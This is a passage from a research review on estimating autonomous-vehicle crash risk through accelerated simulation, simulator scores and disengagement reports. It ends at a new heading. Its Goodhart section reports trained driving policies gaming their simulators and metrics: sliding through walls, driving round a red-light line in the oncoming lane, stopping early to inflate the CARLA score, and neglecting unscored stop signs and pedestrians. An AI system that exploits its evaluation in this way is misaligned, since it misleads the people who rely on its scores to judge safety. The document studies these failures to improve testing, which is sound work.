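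O'Kelly and colleagues' factor is much smaller, although only their study, of the three, tested learned policies with simulated sensor data. The factor is probably smaller partly because their events were less rare. They counted times-to-collision below about 0.14 to 0.25 seconds rather than crashes, and these occurred in 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 500 runs. Importance sampling generally helps more with rarer events, as Zhao and colleagues also found. The factor also excludes the runs used to search for q. That search took 500,000 runs for the laser-scan policy, in addition to the 100,000 used for the estimate, but only 20,000 for the camera policy.

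The largest reductions in the number of drives needed come from Feng and colleagues' track tests, which reached a 30% margin of error in 156 and 117 drives. The 25 million and 21 million drives used for comparison were hypothetical.

The same research group has since proposed using the method in a safety test run by an outside body. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated about 3,500 laps of a test site in Michigan with a newer version of Autoware. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, ordinary simulation would produce a crash about every 330 miles, so an accelerated test is hardly necessary. The test still exposed faults. For example, the car got stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle entered at a particular relative position, a fault that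 Autoware's developers then fixed.

### Failures that the sampler misses

Suppose the policy in the two-situation example also has a fault that makes it crash in one in a million ordinary cut-ins. The true crash rate is then about two in a million. But the test includes only 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, so it has a 99% chance of missing the fault. If it misses the fault, the estimate is about one in a million, half the true rate, with a reported standard error of about 10%. If one ordinary crash does occur, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. These errors would average out over many tests, but a developer usually runs only one.

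Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that when a method misses a failure region, the usual checks can fail to show that its estimate is too low. They also demonstrated this on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer. A simple cross-entropy method found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, while the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting was 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy method that could fit two regions did well, but a developer testing a learned policy doesn't know how many regions there are.

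Splitting can fail in this way because the altered copies stay close to their originals. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes how samples can become trapped in one part of the space and proposes preserving samples in several directions at each level.

O'Kelly and colleagues' results may contain a mild case of the problem. For times-to-collision below 0.19 seconds, 1.3 million plain runs gave a rate of 133 in 100,000, while the cross-entropy estimate was 108 in 100,000. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance but could be, since the researchers compared several thresholds.

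Arief and colleagues propose certifiable importance sampling, which calculates an upper limit on the crash rate instead of a single best estimate. The method uses a first batch of runs to estimate where the policy crashes, then enlarges that region to include everything the safe runs have not ruled out. Next it finds the most likely point in each part of the enlarged region and builds q from distributions centred on these points, so that it samples every part. In a test where a rule-based car followed a human driver, 1,000 runs would be enough to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. Arief and colleagues estimate that this would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

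The guarantee depends on an assumption that any situation more extreme than one that causes a crash also causes a crash. A safe run then proves that all milder situations are safe too. The assumption is plausible for a car that has to brake behind another, but much less so for a learned policy, which might brake for a pedestrian 10 metres away and fail to recognise one at 20 metres. Autoware's roundabout fault, which did not cause a crash, depended on a particular position rather than an extreme one. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the method, uses the same assumption.

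The choice of stand-in for the policy can also cause a test to miss failures. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) multiplies how often drivers make a manoeuvre by how likely it is to cause a crash, and makes the manoeuvres with the highest product more frequent. It estimates the likelihood of a crash with a model of a human driver in place of the policy, so the test concentrates on situations that are dangerous for humans. The test keeps some natural behaviour, so its estimate remains correct on average, but it finds failures in situations that are easy for humans no faster than plain Monte Carlo would. Such failures could matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

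### A wrong traffic model

More runs can eventually reveal a failure the sampler missed, but they can't correct an error in p. Suppose 1 in 10,000 cut-ins is dangerous in real traffic, but only 1 in 20,000 is dangerous in the traffic model. Each crash in the example then has a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.0002, so the estimate is half the true rate. More runs shrink the standard error, which makes the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

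Even a large set of recordings leaves the frequencies of rare events uncertain. Zhao and colleagues built their model from 173,692 lane changes in which the gap was closing. A type of lane change that makes up 1 in 10,000 of these would occur about 17 times in such a sample, which gives its estimated frequency a relative standard error of about 24%. The reported precision of an accelerated estimate usually doesn't account for this error.

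For still rarer cut-ins, the model must extrapolate from a fitted curve. Zhao and colleagues found that exponential and Pareto curves fitted the inverse of time-to-collision almost equally well, and chose the exponential because it was simpler. This choice can greatly change the estimated crash probability. In the earlier example, aggressiveness followed an exponential curve with an average of 1, and the policy crashed when aggressiveness exceeded 14. A Pareto curve with the same average and a slightly heavier tail (a shape parameter of 0.1) would make a crash about 100 times as likely.

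Some behaviour may be missing from the data. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out that recordings often contain only typical driving in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. They model drivers who give too little weight to safety or progress. Sampling with this approach was also 33% faster than with the cross-entropy method. Such a model can generate unrecorded behaviour, but how often that behaviour occurs then depends on the model's assumptions.

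The model can also be wrong about how drivers react in emergencies. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous traffic often leave out the other driver's emergency response, which makes the collisions too aggressive. Without that response, the simulated crash rate may also be too high.

O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimated crash probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate. They add that the method can still find dangerous situations when the model is inaccurate.

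### Searching for failures without estimating a rate

Some methods are designed only to find failures. Adaptive stress testing trains a program to control the disturbances in a simulation, such as the movements of other vehicles. It rewards the program for causing a crash and penalises it for unlikely disturbances, so the search tends to find plausible failures.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial driverless-truck system with adaptive stress testing and with a generative model that samples failures. Both methods found failures in cases where plain Monte Carlo testing found none. This is good evidence that such searches work on commercial software, not only on simple research models.

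On its own, a search for failures gives only a lower bound on the crash rate. If it finds a crash sequence with a natural probability of one in a billion, the crash rate is at least one in a billion, but sequences the search missed could add to it. The number of failures found depends mostly on how long the search ran and how it counts them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that did not affect the policy's driving.

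A developer can still combine the two approaches by using the failures from a stress test to decide where q should put more probability, then drawing new runs from q and weighting them to estimate the crash rate.

### Comparisons with real crash rates

None of these studies compares its estimate for an automated vehicle with that vehicle's crash rate on public roads. Zhao, O'Kelly, Feng and their colleagues compared their estimates with plain Monte Carlo estimates from the same traffic model. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) did the same for a simulated car braking behind another. In 100 million plain runs, the chance of failure was 0.845%, and the accelerated estimate quickly approached that figure. Such comparisons can show that the weighting works, but they can't reveal errors in the traffic model or the simulator because both estimates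 share them.

Liu and colleagues came closest to a comparison with real crashes. Their simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types was also similar to that in Ann Arbor. This supports the model of human traffic, but some agreement is expected because the researchers designed it to reproduce real patterns of dangerous events. The comparison does not test the estimate for Autoware, which depends on how Autoware behaves and how people would react to it.

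Two estimates for Autoware at the same test site differ greatly. Feng and colleagues' comparison figure of 21 million natural drives implies, by the Monte Carlo formula, about 1.4 crashes per million test drives. Liu and colleagues estimate 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. The two rates would agree only if a test drive were less than a metre long. The software version, route and traffic model all differed, so both estimates could be right for their own conditions. But an accelerated estimate from one set-up is clearly a poor guide to another, and without a real crash rate we cannot tell which set-up was closer to real driving.

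Properly checking an estimated crash rate would require a measured rate for a single version of the software, but even Waymo's 200 million miles are spread over many versions.

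## What happens when policies are trained or chosen on the metric

A simulator score can rank existing policies well and still become misleading once developers train new policies on it or use it to choose between candidates, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. The chosen policy may have scored well by luck or because it happens to suit the test. Training may produce a policy that exploits flaws in the simulator, and a policy may perform poorly on whatever the score leaves out. Researchers have observed policies exploiting simulators and breaking unscored rules, but they have not measured how much this raises crash rates on real roads.

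### Choosing the best of many

Suppose that scores and real safety both follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is r. Then

real safety = r × score + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e is everything about real safety that the score doesn't capture. The highest score among 100 policies is on average about 2.5. Selection looks only at the score, so e still averages zero for the winner. With r = 0.5, the winner's expected real safety is therefore 0.5 × 2.5, or about 1.25. A developer who takes the score at face value expects twice the real improvement. The choice is still good on average, but there is about an 8% chance that the winner is less safe than the average candidate.

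The gap between score and real safety grows with the number of candidates. The best-scoring of 10,000 policies is about 3.9 standard deviations above average on the score but only 1.9 above average in real safety. The score is also less useful for comparing the policies that survive selection. Its correlation with real safety is 0.5 across all candidates but about 0.23 in the top tenth by score, so the overall correlation overstates how well the score ranks the finalists.

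*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect the optimizer's curse and relates it to regression to the mean. In this example, the developer could correct for it by halving the winner's score, but that requires knowing r, which takes data on real safety.

Some of the gap can be due to luck. Suppose 100 policies each have a 1% chance of crashing in any simulated scenario, and each drives 1,000 scenarios. They crash 10 times on average, but the best of them typically crashes only about 3 times. On 1,000 fresh scenarios, that policy would crash about 10 times. Testing on fresh scenarios corrects for this luck but not for errors in the simulator, which will favour the same policy again.

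A policy can also score well because its training data suit the metric. Rowe and colleagues make this point about a version of DrivoR that had the best extended NAVSIM score in their comparison. It was trained with SimScale, which picks training examples that do well on that same score. SafeDrive's high NAVSIM collision score may also reflect a good fit to that test, since the policy did much worse on Bench2Drive.

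Selecting policies by their score is much riskier if the score occasionally makes very large errors. When errors are normally distributed, real quality still rises with the score, but more slowly, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains for the training of language models. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are more common, a higher score can accompany a worse result. In that case, safely selecting the top 1% may require a correlation of 0.99995 between the score and real quality.

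Suppose 99 of the 100 policies follow the normal pattern, but a bug gives the last one a score of 5 when its real safety is −2. The correlation across all 100 would still be about 0.35, but the developer would almost certainly choose the dangerous policy. Training makes such cases more likely than they would be by chance, because it favors any behavior that raises the score.

### Exploiting flaws in the simulator

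Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a policy trained in a slightly faulty simulator can learn to exploit its errors and behave in ways that damage a real robot. The clearest measurement of how this affects a score comes from indoor navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation models on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a simulation built from a scan of the same room. The simulator let a robot that touched a wall slide along it. Some models had learned to exploit this by cutting corners through space that a real robot can't enter, because a real robot stops when it hits the wall.

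With the settings from a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. After a few changes to the settings, it rose to 0.844. On a second score, which also rewards short paths, the number of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. The team chose the new settings to maximise the correlation for these same models, so the improvement may be smaller for others. Even after the flaw was discovered, sliding remained the simulator's default, and one published method still trained and tested with it on, according to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025).

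Driving policies have learned similar shortcuts. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In early experiments, the cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the researchers added a limit on tyre grip. Their simulator also represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and the policy learned to avoid the penalty by driving round the line in the oncoming lane. When they tested one of the policies in CARLA, this accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others were counted because CARLA, unlike their simulator, penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

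Policies trained by imitation can also exploit a simulator's flaws. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a driver-assistance product at the company comma.ai. One of their simulators shifted recorded camera images to show the view from a new position, which left visible errors that depended on how far the car was from the recorded path. The policy used these errors, which real camera images don't contain, as a clue to what it should do next.

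A simulator's safety score can be misleading if a policy is tested only against copies of itself. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play and tested them in 1,000 scenes with many interactions. The policies caused almost no collisions against copies of themselves, but about ten times as many against a standard rule-based traffic model that they had not trained with. Their collision rate against that model did not improve steadily over 100 billion steps of training.

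Sisask and colleagues studied such cooperation by setting up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one approaching from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome only once. This kind of cooperation works when both cars run the same policy, but a human on the main road would expect to go first.

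The scoring formula can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a policy's infractions multiply its CARLA Driving Score by a factor q for each kilometre driven. If it stops after s kilometres of a 10-kilometre route, its score is

10s × q^s,

which peaks at s = −1/ln q. With q = 0.8, completing the route scores 10.7, but stopping after 4.5 kilometres scores 16.5. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) identified this incentive and proposed a formula that gives much lower scores to models that stop after one kilometre. The gentler penalty in CARLA's Leaderboard 2.1 also removes the incentive, as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) explains.

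### Neglecting what the score leaves out

A policy can behave badly even in an accurate simulator if the score ignores part of the task. For example, *CaRL* (2025) notes that if a reward penalises only collisions and leaving the road, a car in reactive traffic does best by never moving. Likewise, a limit on safety cost restricts only the events included in that cost.

Sisask and colleagues didn't penalize their policy for failing to stop at stop signs, partly because their map didn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. In CARLA, the policy stopped mainly when another vehicle was coming. In 62% of the 117 violations they reviewed, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24%, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14% it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. A collision count would miss most of these violations, and even the dangerous ones if the other driver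 braked in time.

The reward had no term for interactions with pedestrians either. When a simulated pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the policy usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove across in front. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording measures of actual task performance separately from the training reward, which would expose this behaviour if those measures included interactions with pedestrians.

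### GIGAFLOW's 17.5 years between incidents

The most impressive simulated safety figure for a learned policy comes from GIGAFLOW, the system that Sisask and colleagues were trying to reproduce. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any human data. In a long test, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road.

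The policy did not drive for 17.5 years without a break. The figure is an average over runs of ten minutes, each with 50 cars that all used the same policy. It implies an average speed of about 20 km/h. The test was also easier than the training in several ways:

| | Training | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Driving style | Random, from cautious to aggressive | Cautious for every car |
| Random variation in how cars respond | Yes | Removed |
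| Traffic lights | Random timings, some lights missing | CARLA's normal system |
| Time between decisions | 0.3 seconds | 0.066 seconds |
| Size of vehicles, as the policy perceives them | Actual size | 10 cm larger on each side |

These choices suit the researchers' stated goal of showing that the system can simulate traffic reliably for a long time. They also removed many incidents that came from bugs rather than bad driving. Rare bugs would otherwise have dominated the count, so the team repeatedly watched videos of collisions, fixed the code and trained again. They limited red lights to 10 seconds in training because a policy that values early rewards more than later ones may otherwise learn to run a long red light.

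For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and up to one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. By these figures, GIGAFLOW looks 3.6 or 120 times as safe as a human driver. Neither ratio means much, because the crash definitions and driving conditions differ.

The policy's results in other simulators give a better idea of how much its incident rate depends on the test. In Waymax, which starts from recorded Waymo scenes and uses rule-based traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes of 8 seconds, or one every 31 minutes of driving. The researchers reviewed all of them and judged that the policy could have avoided only five, since most of the others came from faulty traffic behaviour or scenes that began with a collision. Those five still amount to one avoidable collision about every 20 hours, compared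 with one incident every 153,000 hours in the long test. The recorded scenes contain more interactions than ordinary driving, so the Waymax rate isn't an estimate of risk on real roads either.

Applying the 3 million kilometre figure to real roads would require evidence that the policy performs as well with real sensors, a real vehicle, human drivers and the situations of a particular operating domain. In the test, it received the positions of nearby vehicles directly. It also drives differently from people, scoring 0.62 on the Waymo realism challenge, compared with 0.72 for the human recordings. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may be unable to coordinate safely with people. By the 3/p rule, supporting the figure directly would take about 9 million kilometres on real roads without an incident. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues themselves say that claims about the physical world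 must wait for work on transferring the policy out of simulation.

### What helps

Testing in a simulator that played no part in training can expose policies that exploit one simulator's flaws. Distelzweig and colleagues exposed such policies by changing the traffic model. GIGAFLOW passed a similar test, beating the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training on any of them, although it had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. Distelzweig and colleagues credit GIGAFLOW's randomised driving styles with narrowing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic. Rowe and colleagues also found that their gains from self-play carried over to HUGSIM, where their policy beat plain imitation by 14.6 points.

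A second simulator is useful only if it resembles the relevant real-world conditions. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared simulated and real results for robots on four tasks. The correlation with real results was −0.475 for a general simulated benchmark and 0.895 for simulated tests built to match the real conditions. None of these studies checks whether a second driving simulator predicts crashes on the road.

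For fresh scenarios, the best evidence concerns variety in training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often policies collided in rule-based traffic after training on different numbers of maps:

| Training maps | All collisions | Collisions the policy caused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| 100 | 34.6% | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 5.8% |
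| 10,000 | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 7.6% | 3.8% |

Most of the improvement came with the first 1,000 maps, and the last increase in maps didn't reduce the collisions the policy caused. The argument for using new test scenarios at each release comes from the statistics of selection. These studies don't compare a developer who replaces the scenarios with one who keeps the old ones.

Randomising the simulator's physics during training keeps a policy from depending on one exact model of the vehicle. Sisask and colleagues varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% without telling the policy. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Muratore and colleagues trained policies in randomised simulators and used them on two real mechanical systems without further training. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement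 Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2019), policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation drove a full-size car, and two of them were trained with randomised vehicle dynamics.

This is good evidence that randomisation helps policies work outside their simulator, but not that it lowers crash rates. Too much variation can also make training fail, as *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) found with robot arms. Randomisation can't correct an error that every version of the simulator shares. If other cars give way too readily in all of them, varying the tyre grip won't teach the policy to expect less cooperative drivers.

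Real tests can reveal shared errors. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* used real robot runs to adjust the range of simulated conditions, and *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) did so using only the robot's real-world performance. Experiments by Kadian and colleagues also show that real tests can expose a misleading score and help correct it. But these studies were on robots, and none tracked successive releases of a driving policy to see whether the score kept predicting real safety.

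Such a check would compare the simulator's ranking of each new release with results from the road. Some of those road results would have to be kept out of tuning, or developers would start to optimise for them as well. The check would also have to cover more than a few releases, because an uninformative score would still put four releases in the right order one time in 24.

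## What disengagements measure

A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends and a human takes over. Test fleets record enough disengagements to compare one software release with the next long before they have enough crashes to do so. But disengagement counts are limited as a check on a simulator's ranking because they depend heavily on where a company tests, how cautious its test drivers are and which takeovers it reports. Rerunning each takeover in simulation to find out whether the car would have hit something measures danger better, though the result depends on a model of how people react.

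### California's reports

California passed a law in 2012 allowing tests of automated cars on public roads, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the first rules in 2014, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies with a testing permit had to report their disengagements every year until the DMV dropped the requirement in April 2026. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered disengagements that occurred because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies also had to give the cause, the type of road, who ended the automated driving, and each car's monthly mileage.

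The Robot Report notes that each company judged for itself whether safety required a takeover. The table shows some of the results. The 2017 figures come from Insurance Journal (2018) and Claims Journal (2018), and the 2025 figures come from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog's summary of the last annual reports, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Company | Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
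|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 2017 | 1,088 | 824 | 1.3 |
| Zoox | 2017 | 2,244 | 14 | 160 |
| Cruise | 2017 | 127,516 | 105 | 1,214 |
| Waymo | 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Mercedes reported "manual or automatic" disengagements and probably counted almost every handover, so its figure is hardly comparable with Waymo's. In 2025, Zoox drove three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap, since even with only 20 disengagements, the 95% interval for Zoox runs from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Differences in routes, drivers or reporting could explain it. When the DMV published these reports, it warned that they were not designed for comparing companies (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged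 More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026).

The reports also left out a lot of driving, because they covered only driving done under testing permits. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, but the company did not have to report disengagements for its commercial service. Tesla has reported only 562 autonomous test miles in the state since 2016, and none since 2019, according to CBT News.

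### Rerunning the takeover

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, report results from the simulated deployments in which Waymo reruns each takeover as if the test driver had not intervened, a method known as counterfactual simulation. They count every end to automated driving as a disengagement, a much broader definition than California's, and then proceed as follows:

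1. They start a simulated car with the position, speed and acceleration that the real car had just before the takeover. The software that was driving at the time receives the recorded sensor data and continues the drive for a few seconds.
2. They compare the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the paths never overlap, there is no contact.
3. If they do overlap, a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a crash replaces the other road user's recorded movements.
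4. They compare the paths again. Any remaining overlap counts as a simulated contact.
5. They grade the contact by what the car hit and by the speed and angle of impact, on a scale from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries).

The third step removes the false alarms that replayed traffic causes, such as when a recorded car can't brake and hits the simulated one.

Schwall and colleagues reran the old software because Waymo's engineers had since used these disengagements to improve it. Testing the newest version on them would have made it look better than it was.

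The data covered 6.1 million miles with test drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles there up to September 2020. The cars had 20 real contacts, and simulated reruns without the test driver's takeover produced another 27. The researchers counted two of the real contacts as simulated because they would have been worse without the takeover, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

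| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches Waymo's stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |
| Severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle | 3 | 5 |

The two columns look so different because a test driver can do little about being hit from behind at a red light, but can often prevent a crash at a junction. Counting only real contacts would make it seem that the car mostly gets hit from behind, and would leave out the more dangerous kinds of crash that the test drivers prevented. On comparable American roads, crossing and turning crashes make up 24% of fatal crashes, and rear-end crashes make up 5%.

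None of the 47 contacts reached severity level S2 or S3, and nearly all involved a mistake by someone else. In the most severe, which was simulated, another driver turned left across the path of Waymo's car. This is encouraging, but at the human death rate we would expect only about 0.07 deaths in 6.1 million miles, so the data provide almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

### How much depends on the other driver

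Small differences in reaction time can decide whether a rerun ends in a contact. Suppose Waymo's car brakes from 15 m/s at 4 m/s², with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the following driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the following car stops with almost 2 metres to spare. If the driver takes 2 seconds to react, the car hits Waymo's at a relative speed of 6 m/s, or 13 mph.

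Real drivers' reactions vary, but for their published results Schwall and colleagues modeled drivers as always reacting the same way to the same situation. If a modeled driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and avoids contact, but one real driver in five takes 2 seconds and doesn't, the simulation would count no contacts in 100 such takeovers when the expected number is 20. They mention a probabilistic version that would avoid this error, but preferred the simpler one for transparency.

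The assumptions can also add contacts. In the one head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way down the lane late at night. An alert driver might have swerved, but the researchers assumed that this one was impaired or exhausted and would not react, so the simulated car hit Waymo's stationary one at 29 mph.

The order of the steps also introduces a bias. The rerun applies the reaction model only after the recorded paths overlap, so the model can remove a contact but can't reveal a new one. If another driver braked because Waymo's test driver suddenly swerved, the recording includes braking that the software alone might not have prompted, and the rerun could miss a crash.

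Schwall and colleagues call the reruns informative but not definitive, and say later models may change some outcomes. Waymo fitted its own reaction models to recorded human crashes and near-crashes, and outsiders can't rerun them. Still, the method predicts only a few seconds of behaviour from a real starting point, which leaves less room for error than simulating a whole drive.

### Why the raw rate says little about crashes

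In the reruns, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. Since 27 did lead to contact, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements in total, or at least one every 226 miles. If the number leading to contact had doubled, the total would have risen by less than 0.1%, and a slight change in the number of routine disengagements would have hidden the increase.

California's narrower definition excludes most routine disengagements. Waymo reported one disengagement per 11,000 miles in the state for 2018 (*What do California disengagement reports tell us?*) and one per 29,945 miles for 2020 (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). At those rates, 6.1 million miles would produce roughly 200 to 550 reportable disengagements, and the 27 would make up 5% to 13% of them. This estimate is rough because it applies Californian rates to Phoenix and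 assumes that all 27 would have met California's definition. But it suggests that the reported count is a much better proxy than the 99.9% figure implies.

Even so, the reported rate is a product of three factors:

disengagements per mile = difficult situations per mile × share in which the driver takes over × share that the company reports.

A reported disengagement rate depends on how often the car meets difficult situations, how often the driver takes over in them, and what share of takeovers the company reports. None of these is the chance that the software would have crashed. Suppose two companies test identical software. The first meets 10 difficult situations per 1,000 miles, its drivers take over in half of them, and it reports a tenth of the takeovers, so its figure is one disengagement per 2,000 miles. The second picks easier routes with 2 difficult situations per 1,000 miles, and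 its drivers take over in only a quarter of them. If it also reports a tenth of the takeovers, its figure is one per 20,000 miles, a tenth of the first company's rate.

Waymo has argued that it looks for difficult places to test and that disengagements there are "a good thing", as quoted in The Robot Report. The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound because each disengagement can reveal a fault before the car drives without a human. A public ranking based on disengagements gives companies a reason to report fewer of them. They can choose easy roads, classify more takeovers as routine, or tell drivers to wait longer before stepping in. The last is the most worrying because it improves the published figure by making the test more dangerous.

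The count also gives every event the same weight. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving software shutting down. The Assembly's paper attributes the shutdown to tiny rounding errors that a diagnostic function could wrongly flag as a location error. An annual total would count this disengagement, which caused a crash, the same as a precautionary takeover.

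Companies with similar disengagement rates can also have different safety records later. In 2020 Cruise drove 28,520 miles per disengagement, almost as many as Waymo. Three years later it lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and regulators accused the company of misrepresenting the crash. The 2020 rates didn't predict this difference, but one case can't settle how well the rate predicts crashes, and part of the failure was the company's conduct.

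Takeover rates and simulated collision scores can rank policies differently. In the van experiment by Huang and colleagues, the policy that needed far more takeovers at the stop sign had slightly fewer collisions in simulation, although this is only one pair of policies.

### The rate as a trend within one company

The measure is easier to defend when it is used to follow one company over time. The company's definition of a disengagement, training for test drivers and routes may stay much the same from year to year, in which case the unknown factors largely cancel. Cruise improved from 1,214 miles per disengagement in 2017 to 5,205 in 2018 and 28,520 in 2020. Zoox's figure in 2025 was almost 400 times its figure in 2017. More lenient reporting could explain part of such gains, but probably not most of them.

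Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and Consumer Watchdog took this as a sign that Nuro's technology wasn't ready. The drop is too large to be chance, given 103 disengagements in the first year and 244 in the second. But the totals can't show whether the software got worse or the tests got harder.

A company's disengagement trend can change abruptly. Hawkins reports in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California* that Waymo's disengagements rose from 21 in 2020 to 292 in 2021, which the company attributed to a new vehicle. Waymo also tested more that year, so the rate rose by less than the count.

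By 2025 the company was still at 19,234 miles per disengagement, a third below its 2020 figure. Over roughly the same period, its total driverless mileage grew from 74,000 miles to 271.3 million. Most likely, its driverless cars had taken over the ordinary driving, which left the test drivers to test new vehicles, places and skills. A company's success can therefore make its disengagement rate look worse.

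### What replaced the reports

The California DMV's new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It accepted the industry's argument that many takeovers are routine or discretionary. Companies had questioned the data for years, although Claims Journal (2020) called it the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

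Companies must now report several things instead:

- system failures that made a test driver take over
- driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane
- hard braking by the software during tests
- miles driven
- crashes, in the federal format

The new record is still short. Monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

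Hard braking means losing at least 3 m/s of speed, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The company must also report the distance and closing speed to whatever triggered the braking. Regulators can calculate the time-to-collision from those two figures, so they will in effect be collecting near misses. The speed limit condition excludes much harmless braking, but also braking on slower streets, where cars meet many pedestrians.

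Under the California DMV's rule, companies must report a system failure regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened next, so a rerun like Waymo's can't remove an event from the record. But the rule defines a failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a learned policy misjudges a gap while all its parts work normally, and the test driver takes over, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old definition would have counted that takeover if it was needed for safety.

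## Crash records compared with what simulation forecast

Simulator scores, near misses and disengagements are all meant to predict crashes, and Waymo's cars have now driven enough driverless miles for outsiders to count their crashes. They crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities, as Waymo's simulations had suggested. But Waymo's published forecasts covered which crashes its software would avoid, not how often its cars would crash, so this agreement is only weak evidence that its simulator is accurate.

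### Reruns of 72 fatal crashes

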